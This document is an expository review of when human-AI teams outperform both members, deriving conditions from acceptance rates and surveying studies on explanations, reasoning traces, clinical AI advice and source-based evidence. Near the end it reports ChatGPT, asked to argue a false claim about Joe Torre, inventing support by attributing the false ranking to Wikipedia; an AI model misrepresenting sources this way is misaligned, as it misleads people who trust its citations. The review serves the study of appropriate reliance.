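A person needs to know only the rules of a maze to recognise a valid path through it. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe two kinds of intuition that people can apply to an AI's reasons when a task lacks such clear rules. Intuitions about relevance are beliefs about which features should count, for example that race should play no part in predicting whether someone will reoffend. Intuitions about mechanism are beliefs about the direction of a feature's effect, for example that more education makes reoffending less likely.

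These intuitions can be wrong. In one set of hotel reviews that researchers have used, the word "Chicago" was a useful clue to whether a review was fake, though most people would consider it irrelevant. Paid online workers had written the fake reviews about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as a particular street or neighbourhood. A reader who relied on intuition would have dismissed a sound reason. Such intuition gives a person some grounds for suspicion, but not the proof that the rules of a maze provide when a path is valid.

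People who lack relevant knowledge tend to defer to the AI. In an experiment by Chen, Feng and colleagues, 242 people predicted whether someone's income was above $50,000 from their age and education, with the help of an AI's prediction and an explanation. When the researchers replaced the names of the two features with "feature A" and "feature B", participants agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% when they saw the real names. The researchers constructed the profiles and predictions and measured agreement rather than accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether deferring made people's answers worse.

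Chen, Liao and colleagues observed three ways in which participants came to override the AI. Some had a strong view of the answer and had in effect solved the case alone. One of them, for example, knew something about truck drivers' pay. Others judged the AI's reasons and disagreed with the features in its explanation. A third group judged the AI itself, having seen signs that it was unreliable on that sort of case. None of these amounts to verifying the AI's answer against conclusive evidence.

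Even so, participants who saw similar cases outperformed both the AI and their own unaided judgment. They were 71% accurate on both tasks, compared with 62.5% for the AI and 60% to 61% for participants working alone. Copying the true answer of the most similar case would have given only 63% accuracy on incomes and 60% on professions, so participants must have done more than that. They often correctly overrode the AI when it had been wrong about both similar cases.

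The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that an explanation helps only as far as it allows verification, because a similar case doesn't prove anything about the case at hand. It comes from a small, exploratory study whose designers deliberately included a higher proportion of AI errors than normal. Fok and Weld cite it as one of the few studies in which explanations produced complementary performance by exposing flagrant errors.

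## How accurate a check must be for the team to beat both members

With a perfect check, the person would always know whether the AI's answer is right. They would accept every right answer and solve the remaining cases alone, so the team would fail only where both members fail.

Fok and Weld illustrate this with an image-labelling task that has 1,000 possible labels. The AI labels only 10% of the images correctly, but its explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. Working alone, Avery labels 80% correctly and Blake 50%. If the AI's errors are independent of theirs, the accuracy of each team is

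Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55.

Each team outperforms both of its members, even though the AI is nearly always wrong. Blake gains five points and Avery two, because Blake would have mislabelled more of the images that the AI gets right. Blake's team is still much less accurate than Avery alone, although both people use the AI's advice perfectly.

These results depend on how much the members' errors overlap. If Avery already got right every image that the AI gets right, the team would stay at 80%. If all of the AI's right answers fell on images that Avery gets wrong, the team would reach 90%.

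### A check that makes mistakes

Real people accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Fok and Weld give a formula only for the perfect check, but we can extend it with some simple algebra. Let

- *a* be the AI's accuracy;
- *h*₁ be the person's accuracy when working alone on the cases the AI gets right, and *h*₀ on the cases it gets wrong;
- *s* be the correct-acceptance rate, which is how often the person accepts the AI's answer when it is right;
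- *f* be the false-acceptance rate, which is how often they accept it when it is wrong.

Suppose that a person who rejects the AI's answer then solves the case as they would have done alone. When the AI is right, the team succeeds if the person accepts the answer, or rejects it and finds it anyway. When the AI is wrong, the team succeeds only if the person rejects its answer and then finds the right one. The team's accuracy is therefore

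*a*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*h*₁] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*h*₀.

The check matters only on cases that exactly one member would get right. If both would be right, the person reaches the right answer with or without the AI, and if both would be wrong, neither choice helps. Let *O* be the number of cases that only the person gets right, divided by the number that only the AI gets right:

*O* = (1 − *a*)*h*₀ / [*a*(1 − *h*₁)].

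*O* is below 1 if the AI is the more accurate member and above 1 if the person is.

Compared with the AI alone, the team gains (1 − *a*)*h*₀(1 − *f*) by correcting the AI's errors and loses *a*(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *s*) by rejecting right answers that the person can't find alone. The gain is larger if *O* is above (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). Compared with the person alone, the team gains *a*(1 − *h*₁)*s* and loses (1 − *a*)*h*₀*f*, so it comes out ahead if *O* is below *s*/*f*. The team outperforms both members exactly when

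(1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*) < *O* < *s*/*f*.

In the earlier example of 100 hotel reviews, only the person was right on 10 and only the AI on 30, so *O* is 1/3. If the person follows the AI on 27 of those 30 reviews and 4 of those 10, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.4. The team beats both members when *O* is between 0.17 and 2.25, so it does here, with a score of 83. If the person instead follows the AI on 20 of the 30 and 5 of the 10, *O* would have to be at least 0.67, and the team scores 75, below the AI's 80.

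### Three examples

The table applies the formula to three teams whose members err independently, so that *h*₁ and *h*₀ both equal the person's overall accuracy.

| AI alone | Person alone | *s* | *f* | *O* | Required range for *O* | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.14 to 3.00 | 89.6% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.14 to 3.00 | 93.3% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 3.27 | 96.3% |

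The same check that adds almost ten points when the members are equally accurate makes the team worse than the AI when the AI is much stronger. With the 95% AI, the team gains 2.1 points by correcting errors but loses 3.8 by rejecting right answers. To beat the AI, the person has to reject fewer right answers. With *f* at 0.30, *s* must exceed about 0.945. Even if the person never accepted a wrong answer, the team would reach only 94.2%. Less overlap between the members' errors wouldn't be enough either, because even if the person could solve every case that the AI gets wrong, *O* would be only 0.125.

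With a weak AI, the danger is accepting wrong answers. Avery's *O* is 36, so even if Avery accepts every right answer, the false-acceptance rate must stay below 1 in 36, or about 2.8%. At a rate of 5%, Avery's team would score 78.4%, less than Avery alone. Blake's *O* is 9, so Blake's team would still gain almost three points at that rate.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

If a person accepts right and wrong answers equally often, *s* equals *f* and both ends of the required range equal 1. No value of *O* lies strictly between them, so the team cannot outperform both members. Its accuracy is a weighted average of theirs, as in the hotel review example.

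Complementary performance therefore requires discrimination, meaning that *s* must exceed *f*. When it does, the required range always includes 1, so two equally accurate members will gain from even slight discrimination unless they err on exactly the same cases. The further apart their accuracies are, the more discrimination they need. The formula does not depend on the source of the discrimination, which could be checking a path through a maze or knowing which kinds of case the AI tends to get wrong.

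The formula also assumes that the person is equally likely to be able to solve a case alone whether they accept or reject the AI's answer, both when that answer is right and when it is wrong. This may not hold, since a case that is hard to solve is often hard to check. Take the team with two 80% members, and suppose the person accepts 95% of the AI's right answers on cases they could have solved alone but only 70% on the others. Their overall *s* is still 0.90. But accepting a right answer helps only if the person would otherwise have been wrong, so the team's gain from right answers depends on the 70% rate, and its accuracy falls from 89.6% to 86.4%.

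The same link can also help the team. If the person accepts 20% of the AI's wrong answers on cases they could have solved and 70% on the others, *f* is still 0.30 overall, but they lose fewer of their own right answers and accuracy recovers to 88%. The condition on *O* holds without the assumption if we measure *s* and *f* only on cases that exactly one member would get right.

### One-sided checks and confidence

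A check that can only prove answers right, such as a path through a maze, is safest with a weak AI. If the person accepts only proven answers, *f* is 0 and the team cannot do worse than the person. But the team beats the AI only if 1 − *s* is below *O*, so a strong AI must give proof for nearly all of its right answers. On the 100 hotel reviews, *O* was 1/3, so beating the AI required following more than two thirds of the good arguments. The person who followed 45% of the good arguments and none of the bad ones therefore fell short of the AI.

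A check that can only prove answers wrong is safest with a strong AI. If the person accepts every answer they cannot refute, *s* is 1 and the team cannot do worse than the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 60%, refuting one in ten of the AI's wrong answers raises the team's accuracy to 95.3%.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider team members who give calibrated probabilities for yes-or-no answers, so answers given a probability of 95% are right 95% of the time. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a decision, for instance by following the more confident member. They prove that any such rule will sometimes do worse than the least accurate member unless it essentially always follows the same member. The exception is that the rule can safely switch to another member who is completely certain. One member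 could then make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

A member's confidence can be misplaced in the cases where the two members disagree, so high confidence is not enough. Suppose a person gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets 95 right. The AI disagrees with eight of them: all five wrong answers and three of the right ones. The person is perfectly calibrated but right in only three of the eight disagreements, and would do better to defer in those cases. Peng and colleagues show that no rule is guaranteed to succeed in every setting. A rule may still succeed if the members err independently, or if someone has learned from past cases when to trust each of them.

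Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that no rule using only the two members' answers and confidence levels can beat both members once the correlation between their errors reaches a certain threshold. They reason that members with highly correlated errors disagree mainly on cases where both are unsure, so comparing their confidence reveals little about who is right.

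The threshold's location is doubtful. For two members of equal accuracy *a*, their formula reduces to *a*²/(1 − *a*). They put the threshold at 0.8 when accuracy is 0.8, but the formula gives 3.2, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. They acknowledge that the formula is exact only near chance accuracy.

In Guo, Wu and Yiu's largest dataset, which involved sorting images into 16 categories, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, and those above it gained 0.3, which was not distinguishable from zero. This suggests that correlated errors reduce the gain, but the figures should be treated with caution because the paper reports 4,000 human-AI pairs from 145 people and 20 AI models, which can form only 2,900.

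Their bound doesn't apply to a person who inspects evidence for an answer, since such a person has more to go on than confidence. If two equally accurate members have an error correlation of *ρ*, the algebra above gives a gain of

(1 − *ρ*)*a*(1 − *a*)(*s* − *f*),

where *s* and *f* are the acceptance rates on cases that exactly one member would get right. With two 80% members, an *s* of 0.90 and an *f* of 0.30, the team gains 9.6 points if errors are independent and 1.9 points if the correlation is 0.8. Correlation leaves fewer errors for the members to correct, but it doesn't remove the gain if the check still works on the disagreements that remain.

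### Seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a condition equivalent to the range for *O*. They call its two parts Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. Human Correction, which corresponds to the lower limit, holds if people who overrule the AI are right more often than wrong. Algorithmic Correction, which corresponds to the upper limit, holds if people who switch to the AI's answer fix more errors than they introduce. If the team always keeps an answer on which both members agree, it beats both members exactly when both conditions hold. When the AI is the more accurate member, Human Correction alone is enough.

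They also report counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis or assessment, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was real in the X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the others. The table gives *s*, *f* and *O* calculated from those counts, using only cases where either the clinician or the AI, but not both, was right at first.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | *s* | *f* | *O* | Required range for *O* |
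|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.93 to 1.72 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.69 to 2.84 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.75 to 2.37 |
| Inflamed lesions on endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.77 to 2.24 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.81 | 0.10 | 1.06 | 0.21 to 8.09 |
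| Ulcerative colitis on endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.22 | 1.22 | 0.85 to 1.51 |
| Colorectal lesions on endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 0.36 to 2.12 |

*O* falls within the required range in exactly the three studies where the team outperformed both members. This checks the arithmetic but is not evidence for a theory, because the condition follows almost directly from how we count right and wrong answers. The condition could fail only because clinicians sometimes changed an answer that they and the AI had agreed on. In the X-ray study, such changes made 16 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, a net loss of six. The clinicians more than made up for this by adopting 38 right answers from the AI and only five wrong ones. That study used 12 images, so its large gain may not generalise.

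In the colorectal study, the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first on 13% of cases, about twice the share expected if their errors were independent.

In the four studies where the team fell short, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the team did worse than the AI mainly because clinicians ignored good advice. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians who were wrong at first switched only 16% to 41% of the time when the AI was right. Campagner and colleagues describe a different problem, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but clinicians in these studies who were right at first kept their answer against a wrong AI 85% to 91% of the time.

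### Shared evidence

A person may also blend their own estimate with the AI's instead of choosing between them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models someone who does this without noticing that both estimates rest partly on the same evidence. This mistake, known as correlation neglect, leads the person to count the shared evidence twice. For example, a doctor might treat an AI's diagnosis as independent confirmation when both relied on the same test result.

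In the model, *λ* is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The precision of an estimate is the inverse of its variance, so a more precise estimate tends to be closer to the truth. Let *τ*₀ be the precision of what is known before anyone looks at the evidence, *τ*ₕ that of the person's evidence and *τ*ₐ that of the AI's, and let *T* be their sum. The average squared error is 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ) for the person alone and 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₐ) for the AI alone. For the person who blends the two, it is

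1/*T* + 2*λτ*ₐ/*T*².

If all three precisions are 1, each member alone has an average squared error of 0.50. With no shared evidence, the team's error is 0.33. It rises to 0.48 when two thirds of the AI's evidence is shared and to 0.50 at three quarters. Beyond that, the team does worse than either member.

Whether the team beats both members also depends on the AI's precision, which must be between about 0.67 and 1.11 when *λ* is two thirds and the other two precisions are still 1. A weaker AI makes the person less accurate, because the double counting reduces accuracy more than the new evidence improves it. A stronger AI is more accurate alone than the team is. If less than half of the AI's evidence is shared, even a weak AI helps the person.

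Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable AI will always do better without the person. This follows only if people never learn to use the advice better, since someone who correctly allowed for the shared evidence would not lose accuracy by seeing the advice. They suggest designing interfaces that separate new information from what the person already knows. They have not yet tested their model on data.

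### Whether the gain is worth the cost

Even a team that outperforms both members may take too much time or effort to be worthwhile. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost of the interaction from the gain in accuracy. Let Δ be the reduction in error compared with the better member, *c* the cost of the interaction and *r* the smallest reduction in error that an institution will accept per unit of cost. The net gain is

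Δ − *rc*,

and the interaction is worthwhile if this is positive.

Suppose that checking an answer takes one minute, solving a case takes five, and a hospital will spend up to 30 minutes of staff time to avoid one error. If both members are 80% accurate and the person uses the check from the first example, the person rejects 22 of every 100 AI answers. Checking then takes 100 minutes and solving the rejected cases takes 110, and the team makes 9.6 fewer errors than the AI alone. The hospital would spend those 210 minutes to avoid seven errors, so the net gain is 2.6 avoided errors per 100 cases. The person working alone would need 500 minutes.

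With the 95%-accurate AI and the better check, the person rejects only about five answers in 100, and the total time falls to 127 minutes. But the team avoids only 1.3 errors, and avoiding each one takes about 95 minutes. Although the team outperforms both members, the hospital would do better by its own standard if it used the AI alone.

The result depends heavily on *r*. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that an institution could set *r* by an internal rule, adapt thresholds health economists already use, or consult experts and the people affected. They expect hospitals to set a high *r* because interaction is expensive there, although the harm a medical error can do is a reason to set it lower.

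They also describe a fictional forensic examiner who uses a speaker-recognition tool to compare recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. She and the tool usually agree, so working together improves accuracy only slightly. But she has to document each extra round of comparison well enough to defend it in court, which delays investigations and hearings. Her laboratory welcomes the small gains when they take little extra time or work, but does not try to maximise them.

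## Explanations that give only the AI's reasons

Researchers have mostly used feature-importance scores, text highlights and written rationales to try to help people tell right advice from wrong. These are usually rationale-only explanations, which give reasons or influential features but nothing the person can use to check the answer.

### How AI systems produce reasons

Feature-importance scores are easy to obtain from a linear model, because the model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. If the coefficient for bathrooms is $350,000, each bathroom adds $350,000 to the predicted price of a flat.

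Neural networks have no such simple coefficients, so developers must estimate the scores. *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) describes three approaches. Perturbation methods change the input and record how the output changes. For example, if an AI rates a hotel review 80% likely to be fake, but 65% likely without the word "luxury", that word accounts for 15 percentage points. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Attention methods build the selection of inputs into the model. In the paper's model, one neural network picks out words and a second makes the prediction from those words alone.

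Text highlights colour the words with the highest scores. A researcher writes the rationales in some experiments, and a language model does in others.

### A flat with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York City flats with the help of a linear model. They invented one flat with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom and does not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its prediction for this flat was too high.

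A feature-importance explanation would attribute $1.05 million of the predicted price to the bathrooms. A highlight would mark the words "three bathrooms" in the listing, and a written rationale might be that buyers pay more for extra bathrooms. All three could describe the model accurately without establishing whether anyone would pay $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat. To find that out, a buyer would need evidence from outside the model, such as the sale prices of similar flats. A buyer might well find the prediction suspicious, but could do so from the listing alone, without any explanation.

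In the experiment, seeing the coefficients made people less likely to correct the error. The researchers randomly assigned 1,250 online workers to five groups. One group had no model, and the other four saw identical predictions from a model that used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions for ordinary flats no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. For the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price. The same thing happened when 750 new participants saw prices a tenth as high.

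These participants had learned how the model works but not when it is wrong. In a later experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out flats with an unusual layout, and the difference between participants who saw the model's coefficients and those who didn't essentially disappeared. They suspect the details of the model had distracted people from the details of the flat.

### An AI that is less accurate than people

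The price model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done better on ordinary flats by copying its estimates. Carton and colleagues chose cases on which their AI often failed, so that deferring to it would not help.

The study's 480 participants read comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and predicted how many people would consider each one toxic, choosing among four ranges from "small minority" to "large majority". A separate group's earlier ratings determined the correct answers. The AI alone chose the correct range for 37.5% of the comments.

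| Shown with the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Toxicity rated too low | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 10.0 |

Seeing the prediction made people more likely to choose the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding highlights did not change their accuracy or how often they agreed with the AI, and two other styles of highlighting did no better. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and the teams showed no gain over people working alone.

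Highlights did affect the kind of mistake people made. When shown without the AI's prediction, they led people to underestimate toxicity more often, perhaps because people focused on the coloured words and neglected the rest. The AI also highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and people were less inclined to question a lack of highlights than to question highlights they could see. The only clear benefit was that highlights saved about two seconds per comment when people also saw the prediction.

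### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that most earlier experiments had used an AI much stronger than the people. In the study of flat prices, for instance, they reported an average error of $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone. They therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people.

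The study involved 1,626 online workers across three tasks, with about 100 in each condition. In two of the tasks, people judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, unaided people had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

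In each task, one group worked alone and a second saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. Some saw reasons for only the AI's first choice, and others saw reasons for its top two choices. Others saw an "adaptive" explanation, which gave reasons for the first choice when the AI's confidence was high and for the top two otherwise.

For the reviews, software highlighted the influential words. One of the researchers picked out convincing phrases by hand for another group, to test whether better explanations would help. The researchers found no software that could explain LSAT answers adequately, so one of them condensed each explanation in a test-preparation book to at most two sentences. The book explained only the right answers, so the researcher also wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same style.

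Every group with the AI's help outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence were 89% accurate, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. Seeing the same information raised accuracy over that of unaided people by 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT.

Explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence alone in any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people who saw highlights for the AI's first choice scored 88%, about the same as those who saw only its confidence. Given how much scores varied within each group, the true effect of the highlights probably lies between a loss of 2.5 points and a gain of about half a point, so the experiment was large enough to detect a substantial benefit on that task. Neither the adaptive version nor the hand-picked phrases made a significant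 difference, although more people rated the hand-picked phrases as useful.

On beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the AI's first choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the terms of the previous section, *s* and *f* rose together, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. But on book reviews, the same explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged the reviews the AI got wrong correctly, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

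The confidence figure shows which answers are more likely to be wrong, though it doesn't verify an answer either. Of 409 participants who described how they had used the AI, 90 mentioned its confidence, and 24 of these distrusted the AI when its confidence fell below a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%. Only 17 participants said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Participants also learned after every case whether they had been right, so they could work out when the AI tended to fail.

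The LSAT result is harder to explain, because each question has a demonstrably correct answer and the argument for it came from a book that teaches people how to find it. In Laughlin's groups, a sound argument of this kind could persuade the other members. But the LSAT participants also read polished arguments for wrong answers, and two sentences may be too few to show where such an argument fails. Bansal and colleagues think checking the arguments took more effort than checking highlights in a review.

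### Reasoning displayed by language models

These earlier experiments tested classifiers and price models with brief explanations. Many language models now generate a long passage of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some companies show users the trace, and others show a summary. Eight of the nine users surveyed in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), who were recruited for their familiarity with reasoning models, said they reviewed such traces sometimes or often.

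In mathematics, a trace can contain a derivation that a skilled reader can check line by line. For someone who can't follow the steps, the same text is only a rationale. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested such readers in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

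| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this for traces. People who read a trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they told the two apart as well as people who read both sides. Even the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. But each acceptance rate comes from only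 about 100 judgments, so chance could explain differences of a dozen points. The safest reading is that people who were shown reasoning accepted about half of the wrong answers.

Better judgment would not have been enough for complementary performance in this setting, because someone who correctly rejects the AI's answer but can't solve the problem has no answer to replace it with.

Evidence of over-reliance is clearer on easier questions. Palod and colleagues cite *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions. Showing people arguments for both answers may reduce this problem. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who read a language model's arguments for each of two possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong. This finding was exploratory,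 and the experiment gave no evidence that people using the model outperformed the model alone.

Readers may also overlook faults in the reasoning itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers an AI's verdict and reasoning on whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. The researchers planted errors in some of the reasoning and asked each worker whether the reasoning they saw contained an error.

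| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| A step or premise missing | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Missing steps are the hardest of these errors to notice, because the reader has to realise what should be there. They were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models. Readers detected fewer errors when the wording was confident, and were less likely to report one when they agreed with the verdict. In ordinary use people may notice even less, since nobody prompts them to look for errors. The experiment measured whether people spot bad reasoning, not whether they spot wrong answers, and moral verdicts like these often have no provably right answer.

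People who trust an AI more may also choose the less demanding material. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to consult the underlying documents.

### When a bad reason exposes a wrong answer

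The AI's reasons can reveal a gross error even when they can't prove an answer right, though Fok and Weld consider this rare. They expect people to explain away many of the conflicts between the AI's reasons and their own intuitions.

Palod and colleagues' data give some support to the more hopeful view. Participants rated whether each trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. From the reported percentages, we can calculate how often they accepted right and wrong answers for each rating. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between them. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones, so they caught most of the errors but also rejected nearly half of the right answers. A trace that made little sense may have served as a warning, or people may have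 first decided the answer was wrong and then marked down the trace.

An image-classification study by Taesiri and colleagues (2022) may be another example. The AI explained its label by showing similar images, and a person who sees that these supposedly similar images show a different kind of animal has good reason to doubt the label. The teams outperformed both members, but Fok and Weld note that teams given only the AI's recommendation and confidence did too, so the result doesn't show that exposing flaws made the difference. The small study of income and profession predictions described earlier, where similar cases helped people override the AI, is better evidence that exposing flaws can make a difference.

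### Debugging and audit

Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about single cases. They accept that explanations may help developers debug a model, or help auditors judge whether its reasoning will hold up on new cases. Both tasks depend on how the model behaves over many cases, and a description of its reasons is directly relevant to that.

Bansal and colleagues mention a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. An explanation of the whole model showed that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk, and medical experts suspected a spurious correlation. A hospital could repair or withdraw the model because of this discovery without knowing which past predictions were wrong. A doctor with an asthmatic patient could also infer that the predicted risk was probably too low, but would still have to estimate the true risk some other way. The doctor would not learn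 whether predictions for other patients were correct.

The type of explanation matters for debugging as well. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022) reports an experiment in which people tried to edit a text so that a classifier became less confident of its answer. When the classifier was a simple linear model, people who had seen its coefficients during training did better than those who had seen no explanation. When it was BERT, a more complex neural network, highlights explaining individual answers did not help, but an explanation of BERT's general behaviour, taken from a linear model trained to imitate it, did. This supports explaining a whole model to the people who maintain it, but not showing highlights to someone deciding a single case.

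### Reasons that point to something in the case

Some written explanations help by pointing out something the reader missed. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) showed participants online comments, each with a sentence stating the prejudice it implied. On toxic comments that were hard to recognise as toxic, explanations written by a language model improved performance by 2.4%, and those written by experts improved it by 7.2%.

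Carton and colleagues found no such benefit from highlighting toxic words. A highlight shows which words influenced the AI, but the reader still has to work out why they might offend. If an explanation says that a joke implies immigrants are lazy, the reader can check that specific claim against the joke, though this still takes interpretation.

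## Explanations that supply evidence

An explanation supplies evidence when it contains or points to material that a person can use to judge the AI's answer without trusting the AI. Examples include a path through a maze and a calculation the person can follow. For factual questions, the material is usually a passage from a source or a link to one.

### One answer with three kinds of support

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives the example of an AI that checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C and concludes that they are. The table adapts this example to show three ways of supporting the same answer.

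| Shown with the answer | What the person can check |
|---|---|
| A rationale: strawberries contain so much vitamin C that a modest serving covers an adult's daily needs | Whether this agrees with what they already know |
| Two quotations: adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, and 100 g of raw strawberries contain 58.8 mg | Whether the figures support the answer, provided the quotations are genuine |
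| Links to the two pages that give these figures | Whether the pages really give the figures, what else is on them, and whether they support the answer |

A quotation takes the least effort to check, but the person has to trust that the AI copied it correctly and left out nothing important. A link removes the need for that trust, but only if the person opens it and finds the right passage.

In the original example, the AI quotes a third source, which gives the vitamin C content of fresh strawberries as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. At the low end, 100 g would supply only an eighth of what an adult needs in a day. The AI's summary cites this source but omits the range and relies on the higher figure of 58.8 mg. Someone who read only the summary would have no reason to doubt it, because the disagreement between the sources is visible only in the quotations.

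### Passages compared with written explanations

In an early experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared passages from a source with a language model's account of them. Eighty online workers each judged whether 20 claims were true or false, and half of the claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool others.

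The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims, and the second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program. The third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, based on the same paragraphs. The fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, and the fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

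| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, participants were 73% accurate with the paragraphs and 74% accurate with the explanation, compared with 59% with neither. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, participants with its explanation were less accurate than those with neither, while those with the paragraphs were not.

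Participants often said an explanation convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. In one case, the researchers asked ChatGPT to argue that the baseball manager Joe Torre, who ranks fifth in history for games won, ranks third. It wrote that he ranks third according to Wikipedia. Text like this resembles evidence, but it is still a rationale, because a reader who can't see the source has to trust the AI's account of it.

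Participants who caught ChatGPT's errors without the paragraphs mostly did so because an explanation contradicted itself. Those who had both the paragraphs and the explanation relied mainly on the paragraphs. They were no more accurate when ChatGPT was wrong than participants who had only the paragraphs, and they took slightly longer. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

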